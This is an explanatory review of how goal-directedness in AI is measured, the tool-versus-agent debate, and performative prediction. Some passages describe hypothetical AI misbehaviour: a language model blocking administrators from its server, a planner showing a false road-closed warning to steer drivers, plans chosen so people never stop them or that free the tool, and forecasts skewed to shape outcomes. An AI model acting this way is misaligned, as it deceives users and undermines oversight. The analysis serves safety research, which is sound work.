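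Suppose a weather program forecasts rain whenever the barometer is low and dry weather whenever it is high. The forecasts closely match the weather but don't affect it, so the program's MEG with rain as the goal is 0. With accuracy as the goal it is 0.69, because what the program prints affects whether the forecast is correct. The influence condition thus distinguishes predicting rain from causing it, but only if the proposed goal concerns the weather and not the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues mention an extreme version of this problem. If a goal can be about a system's own actions, then every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces wouldn't be very insightful.

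MEG can rise with the number of decisions and with the difficulty of the goal. In a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, the best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. Adding one to three more goal squares made the goal easier, and the scores fell to between 17 and 21. More policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it.

The finished thermostat shows how far MEG is from the causal definition. If it always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one, it gets the maximum score for keeping the room comfortable. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat reliably makes the room as uncomfortable as it can, and it still gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues note that policies that do worse than chance could be given negative scores. That would help, but no one could tell from the thermostat's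 positive score with a heater what it would do with a cooler. The researchers acknowledge that MEG's main drawback is that a score from one set of circumstances may not hold in others, and suggest that measuring it again after interventions may solve this.

They also object, fairly, that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Its discovery procedure finds an agent if the model of the mouse represents the cheese's location as a mechanism, but not if it represents the location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. MEG doesn't depend on this choice.

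### Cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Many of their arguments are variations on the mouse example.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, the grid has no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They say that by this definition "any agent is goal-directed toward anything outside of its influence". This is wrong as a criticism of MEG, because MEG is 0 in that case. They reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But a score of 0 means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

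A better objection is that MEG can't detect the goal of a hungry mouse searching an empty grid. The mouse does seem to be looking for cheese, just as Scheffler's man is looking for a passport that burned. The causal definition can detect this goal because it also covers what the mouse would do if the grid contained cheese, which an experimenter can test by adding some.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They grant that the theorem about influence may already deal with this case. The causal definition also excludes the stone, because the stone does the same thing wherever the cheese is.

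In the *black hole collector* example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the theorem applies depends on what it means to affect an outcome, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states that are equally good by the proposed standard. But MEG can be calculated here without the theorem. If every policy is equally successful, the only model policy is the random one, so MEG is 0. The experimenter could test whether the mouse wants to reach the black hole by opening an escape route on one side and seeing whether the mouse takes it.

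Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. For any description of a goal, someone can add another detail and ask whether that detail is part of the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not accept cream cheese, or cheese it could only eat tomorrow. Both MEG and the causal definition face this problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if a modeller leaves out the real utility but includes its causes, the procedure will label those causes as utilities. A model that includes cheese but not hunger will therefore represent the mouse as wanting cheese for its own sake.

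An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals that would lead to different behaviour, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese. The mouse's response is a fact about the mouse. The possible details are endless, so no finite series of experiments will identify one exact goal, but many practical purposes don't require one. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might block administrators' access to the server it runs on. The administrators mainly need to know whether it would find another way to block them if they closed the first. Whether its goal is to protect its weights or to avoid interruption matters only where those goals would lead to different behaviour.

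In the last variation, two mice can each smell the cheese and see what the other decides. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a cycle and the usual calculations no longer work. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that game theory offers methods for such cases, but these methods assume a restricted set of strategies, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The problem arises partly because they describe the mice as moving simultaneously and yet seeing each other's moves. Recording the moves moment by moment would remove that cycle, though each mouse would still have to guess what the other was going to do.

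This objection applies to MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues define for a single agent's decisions. The causal definition handles it better in principle, since *Discovering Agents* allows cycles among mechanisms and can identify several agents at once. However, it requires every agent to respond optimally to the others, which is a strong assumption for two mice. It also fails if the mice cooperate. The procedure wrongly assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot with a shared utility to one agent, and it would do the same with two mice that both benefit whichever of them finds the cheese.

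Jørgensen and colleagues partly avoid the computational problem by treating a group as a single agent and checking whether this still predicts what happens after an intervention. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much to pollute, and then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might. When each country adopted the median vote, a model that treated countries as agents had an error 89 per cent smaller than that of a forecast of no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9 per cent worse than that forecast. In this simple simulation, whether a country behaved like one agent depended on how it made decisions, and the researchers could measure the difference without following every citizen's reasoning.

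Rajcic and Søgaard also make a more general argument. They observe that, for Dennett, several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if they all predict well. They argue that anyone who accepts this view can't also claim that a score reveals an objective property of the system, because the score describes how well a model fits. This is a good point about measures based on Dennett's view, and the inventors of those measures partly agree. Orseau and colleagues call their result a subjective probability, and MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

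The argument is weaker against the causal definition. The modeller still chooses the boundary and variables, but once these are fixed, whether a system adapts to a reversed heater doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the description useful. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI systems in realistic simulations and observing how their behaviour changes under different constraints, without trying to define their goals. In practice, this would involve many of the same experiments as testing the causal definition.

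### Changing the environment around a language model

Researchers have begun to run such experiments on language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids toward a goal square, one step at a time. They first changed the grids in ways that don't affect difficulty, by rotating them, reflecting them, and swapping the start with the goal, and found no significant difference in the model's performance.

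They then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Next they removed the door, which made the key useless. This resembles the step in the discovery procedure where the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the model collected the key only to open the door, it should have stopped collecting it, but it still did so in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of all its wasted moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

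The model may slightly prefer keys, or it may have a habit from training data in which keys are usually worth collecting. It is hard to tell which from its behaviour in these grids. Arghal and colleagues also caution that a system may fail to reach a goal it has because it lacks the ability. They therefore examined the model's internal activity, and from it decoded a rough map of the grid with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, including some that were wrong for the real grid. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) similarly proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

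In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues expected that a trained policy would generally not adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, because it couldn't learn of the change without retraining. The experiments with keys suggest an exception, because a language model can learn of the change from its prompt. GPT-OSS-20B's weights were the same in every grid, but its prompt described the current layout, and it mostly stopped collecting keys when there was no door to open. For systems like this, the finished program can pass at least some of the tests that a finished thermostat fails, even without counting its designers or training.

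## The tool versus agent dispute over displaying a plan and carrying it out

A route planner and a self-driving car can compute the same route from the same map. The planner shows the route to someone, and the car drives it. In a 2012 review of the Singularity Institute, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about advanced AI were neglecting this difference. The institute, a research group, expected a very intelligent machine to be an agent and hoped to give it a friendly goal. If a machine could be just as intelligent without acting on its conclusions, much of that work might be unnecessary.

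### Karnofsky's argument

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* describes tools and agents as two-step programs that share the first step, which is to use a data set D to calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P. In the second step, an agent carries out A, while a tool explains the result to its user, including what A is, what intermediate effects it would probably have, and which other actions would also give a high P.

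Karnofsky's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In nearly all software, programmers can separate scoring the options from carrying out the best one, so they can write a program that only displays its results.
2. Displaying the results is not an instruction to maximise anything. Google Maps has no quantity that it could increase by tricking a driver.
3. A tool may therefore misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone. Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

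Some people had objected that a planner might do something dangerous to collect the information it needed. Karnofsky answered by stipulating that the tool treats the data set D as fixed, much as some later designs for safe predictors fix the training data. If more data would help, the tool reports this and explains how to get it, and people decide whether to collect it. The tool is therefore open loop at run time.

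Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss a short program that goes through a fixed list of actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it by what the user asked for, and stores the best so far. Its last line reports the best action. Karnofsky wrote that such a program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted, but that the danger would come from the users.

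### Putting the action back

If programmers can replace "carry out A" with "display A", someone else can change it back. In an exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the planner for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends it. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably be easy to add, but thought few people would want one. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two, and Karnofsky considered connecting them neither easy nor tempting.

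Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, thought it was very tempting to add the step that acts. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he observes that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in route planners. Most software also acts without first suggesting anything to a user. For example, a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that display things because they look at them. This is good evidence about what people will build, and the writer Gwern Branwen later argued that competition turns tools into agents. But it doesn't refute Karnofsky's first premise, which only requires that programmers can leave out the step that acts.

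Yudkowsky also doubted that the calculation would be as simple as the loop suggests. No program can score every possible plan for a hard problem, and even a route planner probably tries promising routes first. It is easy to check where a given sequence of Rubik's Cube moves leads, but by Yudkowsky's account it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner better than people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. Tallinn similarly worried that a program might take over vast computing resources just to find an answer. Fixing the data set doesn't prevent this, since the program still has to choose what to compute.

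### What a report is for

Yudkowsky's main objection is that somebody has to specify how the program chooses what to display. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check that the resulting protein will fold as predicted. The program could be required to give an explanation that the user will understand, but it would then have to predict what each possible explanation would lead the user to believe and pick one on that basis, which makes the explanation an action selected for its effect on a person.

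In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die, whatever anyone does, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

The program would choose this answer only if its score depended on what happened after the patient read it. Scoring the report's accuracy doesn't help, because the forecast is self-fulfilling. If the designers instead score how good the outcome is, a false report that leads to a better outcome can score higher than a true one. If they score how happy the user is, the program may score highest by persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky claimed only that "just make suggestions" doesn't specify a program, not that any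 particular failure was certain.

Karnofsky replied in the comments that the program could print its plan by a fixed procedure that doesn't maximise anything, and could answer questions about the plan's effects in the same way. People would read the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Google Maps already works somewhat like this. Nobody could understand a dump of its calculations, but people can understand the result well enough from the route map.

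Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't extend to harder problems. The winning entry in a competition to predict film ratings for Netflix blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it recommended a film would be much harder. A fixed procedure also has to leave out most consequences. Suppose there are two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. If a program has no information that the music matters, its output may not mention the loss.

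That omission could do real harm, but it isn't deception, because the program would leave out the same facts no matter how the family would react. Karnofsky's conclusion was about deception, and it seems right for a fixed display. Yudkowsky granted that it was "not unthinkable" to build a superhuman planner that people could understand without the program reasoning about what they would understand, although it would at least be hard. The remaining dispute was over whether a fixed display would still be good enough once the plans became complicated. If it weren't, the easiest improvement would be to score displays by how users respond to them, which would make Karnofsky's second premise false.

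### Two planners with the same screen

A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asked what the planner is supposed to predict. It could predict what will happen if people carry out an action, or what will happen if the program outputs that action. The two predictions can differ even for a route planner.

Suppose a driver's usual road takes 50 minutes. Route A takes 40 minutes, and every driver will follow it. Route B takes 30 minutes but looks complicated, so only one driver in five will follow it and the others will take their usual road. A planner that assumes people follow its directions compares 40 minutes with 30 and displays B. A planner that predicts the effect of each display gets 40 minutes for A, while for B it gets

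0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 50 = 46 minutes,

so it displays A. This seems considerate. But if the second planner can also choose the wording, it can do better by displaying B with a false warning that the usual road is closed. If every driver believes the warning, the average falls to 30 minutes.

Both planners use a fixed map, display one route and receive no report of what follows. The last check in *Discovering Agents*, which removes the effect of a system's output, would show which one might mislead drivers. A wiring diagram wouldn't, because neither planner has a run-time loop. If drivers stop looking at the screen and the traffic then changes, the first planner still switches to whichever route is now fastest, because its ranking never depended on what drivers did with it. For the second planner, every display now leads to the same result, so it has no reason to switch. Only the second planner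 chooses its display for its effects, which makes it an agent in the sense used in this debate.

A selection loop could turn the first planner into the second without anyone intending it. A company that keeps whichever wording gets customers to their destinations sooner will end up keeping the false warning.

### Plans that nobody would stop

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, considered a more ambitious request: to prevent human suffering. An agent might do this by killing everyone. A tool would list that plan alongside one that cured all diseases, and people could pick the cure. Armstrong doubted that the choice would be so clear. An efficient plan would more likely consist of funding one laboratory, sending an email to a certain politician, and typing a long series of commands, so people would have to rely on a summary of the plan.

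In Armstrong's view, the criteria for a good summary replace an agent's utility function, and errors in them are just as dangerous. For example, if a summary counted as good when people in the future would agree with it, a plan to alter people's minds until they agreed would meet the standard. People couldn't safely choose the criteria by comparing sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the underlying plans did. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought was better than nothing but weak security.

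Armstrong also considered a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could carry it out. People following a tool's instructions would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop, so the plan would fail and the tool wouldn't propose it. The plans at the top of the tool's list would be those that people never wanted to stop, or wanted to stop only when it was too late. Many would also involve consulting the tool again or freeing it from its restrictions, since few resources are more useful than a superintelligent program.

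This argument applies to a planner that predicts whether people will keep following its plan. A planner built on the assumption that people will complete every step might well put the murders at the top of its list, where anyone could read and reject them. Karnofsky had this safeguard in mind. But a planner that doesn't predict people's reactions gives poor advice about anything that requires their cooperation. Someone who wants to build a bridge needs to know whether the builders will accept the schedule and whether the neighbours will sue. The designers would have to let the program predict those reactions while keeping the user's reaction to the plan out of its score.

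Armstrong concluded that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent. That is fair for a superhuman planner whose plans nobody can check, but too pessimistic for programs like Google Maps, whose users can see where a route goes and leave it at any time.

### Trying many options and acting once

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A *selection* process tries out options, gets an evaluation of each, and outputs one. It can consider any option at any time, and trying a bad one only wastes computing time. A *control* process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, acts in the world along a single path. It gets partial feedback along the way, and each action affects what it can do next.

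We can fairly easily measure how well a selection process works by comparing its output with an option picked at random. A controller follows only one path, so measuring its success requires some assumption about what else could have happened.

Demski illustrates control with a series of examples:

- A bottle cap keeps water in very reliably, but it has no useful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it.
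- A plant works like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves a good deal in a complicated environment, although no part of it obviously represents a target.
- A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but Demski suspects that it calculates its course from formulas without comparing alternatives.
- A chess program has to play each real move well, so it is a controller. But it chooses the move by examining a great many possibilities, so it has a selection process inside.

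Demski was responding to a proposal to call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through options. That definition would include the chess program but exclude the plant, and Demski thought that systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program.

A route planner selects without controlling, so it is at neither end of this series. It may compare thousands of routes and discard nearly all of them without affecting anyone, but it never steers the car. Karnofsky's tool likewise only selects, while the agent also uses the result to control something. A planner can therefore be far more sophisticated than a thermostat, which controls without selecting, and still have less direct influence on the world.

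The distinction between selection and control isn't perfectly sharp. A search can't recover the computing time it has used, so deciding which option to examine next is itself a small control problem. A gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds can try any machine at any time, as in selection, but Demski counts this as control because every loss is real. Demski ended up unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing one. The difference is clear at least in a planner, which can consider a bad route in memory without losing the time and fuel that driving it would waste.

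### A missed turn

Now suppose a navigator tracks the car as it moves. When the driver misses a turn, the navigator detects the new position, then works out and displays a new route, which the driver follows. The destination is the reference value, the satellite receiver is the sensor, the missed turn is a disturbance, and the driver and car together are the actuator. The software, driver and car therefore form a closed loop that brings the car to its destination.

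Navigation software alone doesn't form a closed loop. If a passenger leaves it running on a bus, it will compute a new route whenever the bus departs from the old one, but the bus will continue on its usual route. The program and its inputs may be exactly the same as in a car, but nobody acts on the output. By that standard, a thermostat's wall unit isn't a closed loop either, since it can't heat anything without a furnace. The difference is that the furnace responds every time, whereas a driver may ignore the software's directions.

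Rosenblueth and colleagues classify an object as passive when the energy for its output comes from outside it, as with a soaring bird. By that definition, a navigator is passive with respect to the car's motion, and a thermostat's wall unit is passive too, unless the furnace counts as part of the thermostat. They begin with an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" but don't explain how to decide where the object ends.

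Flint's *The ground of optimization* avoids the problem by considering the whole system. Flint argues that the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A person can't earn money without a liver, but that doesn't make the liver an optimizer with the goal of earning money. Similarly, a driver in a strange town may be lost without a navigator.

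But a car's parts are easier to replace than a person's, and replacing them shows where the goal comes from. If a paper map replaces the navigator, the driver still heads for the same address, only more slowly. A different driver will type in a different address. If a self-driving car has already received its instructions, replacing its sleeping passenger with another wouldn't change where it goes.

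Abel and colleagues would say that every part of this analysis depends on a frame. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which one could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The navigator raises the same question, and their other conditions for agency are no easier to settle:

- An agent has to be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall isn't when a wrecking ball knocks it down. The driver turns the wheel, but because of what the screen shows.
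- An agent has a goal, but behaviour alone can't establish one. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does.
- An agent adapts. The navigator adapts if every new route counts as a change in behaviour. If not, it is a fixed rule that always gives the same route for the same position and traffic.

A practical question makes the choice of frame less arbitrary. An insurer who asks whether the software could take a car somewhere against the driver's wishes should consider the software separately. A traffic authority that wants to predict where cars will go after a road closes should include the drivers. It is a mistake to answer one question with the boundary that suits the other. A program and an employee who approves all its suggestions work much like the critic and actor in *Discovering Agents*, even if the company calls the program only a tool because each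 suggestion needs approval.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes sorting systems by how they process information instead of using frames. Class I systems have no memory. Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules. In Class III systems, the rules change with the system's activity, which the paper treats as necessary for agency. A navigator with fixed code would be in Class II at most, so it would not be an agent, no matter who follows its directions. However, the paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of device. Either class is defensible, because a thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to remember whether it is on, while one with a single threshold doesn't. So this classification also depends on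 which details the description includes.

The causal criterion also requires testing the navigator with a driver who always confuses left and right. An ordinary navigator will compute a new route after every wrong turn and keep giving correct directions, which the driver will keep reversing. It adjusts to the car's position but not to the changed effect of its directions, just as a finished thermostat can't adjust to having its heater replaced with a cooler. A navigator that learned to say "left" to get a right turn would be adapting to its influence on the driver.

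The table compares the three criteria. The goal is hitting the target for the shell, reaching the bottom of the bowl for the marble, maintaining the set temperature for the thermostat, and arriving at the destination for both route programs. The disturbance column uses Flint's definition; the marble would fail Powers's stricter test. The static planner assumes drivers will follow its directions. The planner that chose what to display based on the effect on drivers would get the same results as the static planner in the first two columns but would count as an agent under the causal criterion.

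| System | 1943 criterion: error from a goal corrects active behaviour | Disturbance criterion: the system still reaches the same end | Causal criterion: the system would adapt if its outputs had other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed shell | No; passive once fired | No; a gust moves it off course for good | No; yes with the gunner |
| Marble in a bowl | No; passive | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, with its furnace | Yes, with its furnace | No; yes with its designers |
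| Static route planner | No; no signal returns from the journey | No; it can't correct a missed turn | No; it would show the same route if nobody followed it |
| Rerouting navigator | Software alone, no; with driver and car, yes | Software alone, no; with driver and car, yes | Software alone, no; with driver and car, yes |

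## Forecasts that change the outcomes they describe

A forecast of heavy traffic can change the traffic, because some drivers who read it take another road. This is *performative prediction*, in which publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome it describes. It creates a feedback loop between the predictor and the world, even if nobody designed one.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two medical examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The forecast then looks correct in the records, although it may have done harm. If a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, which makes a helpful forecast look wrong.

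### The dispute over public forecasts

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a thesis published in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Suppose a ministry forecasts a high price for wheat. Farmers plant more, and the price falls. If the ministry lowers its forecast to allow for this, farmers plant less and the price rises, so each correction seems to require another.

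A forecast can also make itself true. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and by the next day the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it false. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it.

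Merton was mainly concerned with racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. Many Black workers, excluded from the unions and short of work, then took jobs from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton argued that the exclusion came first because strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit them. Strike records from before the unions changed their policy could not have shown this, because they also fitted the unionists' explanation.

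### Why a correct public forecast can exist

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that Morgenstern's regress can end. Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts the same year. Both papers used a theorem from topology, but the argument is simple for a single probability.

Suppose a ticket website forecasts whether each concert in a long series will sell out. A high forecast makes people hurry to buy, so announcing the probability *p* causes the concert to sell out with probability

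f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The true probability is 0.3 if the site announces 0 and 0.8 if it announces 1, so the first forecast is too low and the second is too high. If *f* is continuous, f(p) − p must therefore be zero somewhere in between. The forecast at that point is still correct after people react to it, which makes it a *self-consistent forecast*, or a fixed point of *f*. Here it is 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Any continuous reaction has at least one such forecast, because a true probability can't be below 0 or above 1.

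The proof doesn't require the forecaster to reach the fixed point by successive corrections. The philosopher Roger Buck thought it did, which Grunberg and Modigliani called an "admittedly tempting mistake" in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965). Suppose that people dislike crowds, and that announcing a probability *p* of a crowded beach makes the true probability 1 − *p*. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct on the first day, but a forecaster who starts at 0 and changes each forecast to match the last result will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

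To announce the self-consistent forecast on the first day, the forecaster must know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much they will believe the forecast. If the ticket site had half as much influence, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the self-consistent forecast would be 0.4 instead of 0.6. Palacio-Vera therefore concludes that a correct forecast might exist without any forecaster finding it. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist at all unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

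There may also be more than one correct forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers' reactions make the true probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three forecasts are self-consistent, but only 0.1 and 0.9 are stable. If the newspaper announces 0.5, the true probability is 0.476, and repeated corrections lead down to 0.1. If it announces 0.7, the true probability is 0.718, and corrections lead up to 0.9. The forecast is eventually accurate in both cases, but the bank will probably survive in the first and probably fail in the second. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries that any rule a system uses to choose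 among such forecasts gives it a way to influence events.

### When retraining settles down

The ticket site probably doesn't know *f*, but it can still refit its forecast to recent sales, which creates a retraining loop. If its first forecast is 0, then 30 per cent of concerts sell out, so it raises the forecast to 0.3. With that forecast, 45 per cent sell out. The next forecasts are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, each half as far from 0.6 as the one before.

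Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. If ℓ is the loss, a measure of error on one example *Z*, the model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

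A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it produces. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that this model produced. Retraining compares models on the data that the current model produced, so it stops changing a model once the model is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

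ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the sensitivity of the data, is the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ, so that each round of training has a single best answer. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. If the sensitivity exceeds γ/β, retraining can fail to converge. For the squared error of a single probability, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity must be less than 1. The concert forecast has a sensitivity of 0.5, which is why its distance from 0.6 halves with each round.

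They also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, who respond by altering details such as their number of credit lines. Only the applicants' starting details came from real credit data. Retraining the model settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their details a little and diverged when they changed them a lot. The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution of data, which may not hold if people gradually learn to distrust its forecasts.

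Once retraining has settled, the site's influence is no longer visible in its records. Concerts with a forecast of 0.6 sell out 60 per cent of the time, just as they would if nobody read the site. Perdomo notes that someone looking only at these data might think the forecaster was merely very good. To detect the influence, the site would have to announce a different forecast for such concerts, such as 0.4, and see the sell-out rate fall to 0.5.

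### The best-scoring forecast is false

Suppose the site is scored by squared error, so that announcing *p* costs (1 − p)² if the concert sells out and p² if it doesn't. The expected error is then

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the outcome, which is greatest when the true probability is one half, and the second comes from the inaccuracy of the forecast.

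| Announced probability | True probability | Error from uncertainty | Error from inaccuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

With this reaction function, the total expected error simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1p, so the site gets its best score by announcing 1.0. It then tells everyone that the concert is certain to sell out, although one in five such concerts won't. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the expected error, but it also makes sales more predictable, which removes 0.08.

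The usual case for scoring forecasts by squared error is that it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. That guarantee assumes the report doesn't affect the outcome, so it doesn't apply here. The logarithmic score, which developers commonly use to train language models, is also proper, and its guarantee fails here too. It imposes an infinite penalty if an event that the forecaster called certain doesn't happen, so the best announcement drops from 1.0 to about 0.82, which makes the true probability about 0.71.

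Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, some reaction functions have exactly one self-consistent forecast, yet a different forecast scores better. They also show that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except perhaps when it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

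They also limit how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, the limit is

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where *L* is the most that the true probability can change for each unit of change in the forecast. In the concert example *L* is 0.5, so a forecast of 1.0 could be wrong by at most 0.25, and it is wrong by 0.2. If the self-consistent forecast were just above one half, with the same slope, the site would still do best by announcing 1.0, and the true probability would be only about 0.75. A forecaster with very little influence has much less to gain. If *L* is 0.01, the error is at most half a percentage point.

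They also ran numerical experiments on events with five possible outcomes, generating random linear reaction functions and obtaining results for 948 of them. They measured inaccuracy as the Euclidean distance between the announced and true lists of probabilities, which averaged 0.10. For comparison, the concert forecast of 1.0 has an inaccuracy of 0.28 on this scale, since both of its probabilities are wrong by 0.2. The theoretical limit based on *L* alone exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.40 on average. Nobody knows whether real audiences react like random linear functions, so these figures are better evidence that large errors are possible than that they are common.

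For yes-or-no events, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, *L*. Oesterheld and colleagues use a rule whose penalties grow exponentially with the probability, as e^(*Kp*). The best-scoring forecast then exceeds the true probability by at most *L*/*K*, so with *L* at 0.5, keeping the error within one percentage point requires a *K* of 50. But then the same mistake is penalized about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained on such a rule might hardly learn to forecast events near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that for three or more outcomes no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

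A forecast can have a small error and still contribute to a very bad outcome. In the bank example, announcing 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain makes the true probability 0.946 and lowers the expected error to 0.054, the lowest available. Most readers would consider a forecast that is off by about five percentage points excellent, but this one has helped to destroy the bank. Accuracy alone therefore isn't a good measure of whether a forecaster that can influence the outcome is safe to consult.

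### Reactions that jump

The argument that a self-consistent forecast exists assumes that the reaction to a forecast varies continuously with it, but many real reactions do not. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether a student gets that help. In an extreme case from Perdomo and colleagues, an event always happens if the forecast is below one half and never happens if it is above. Repeated retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

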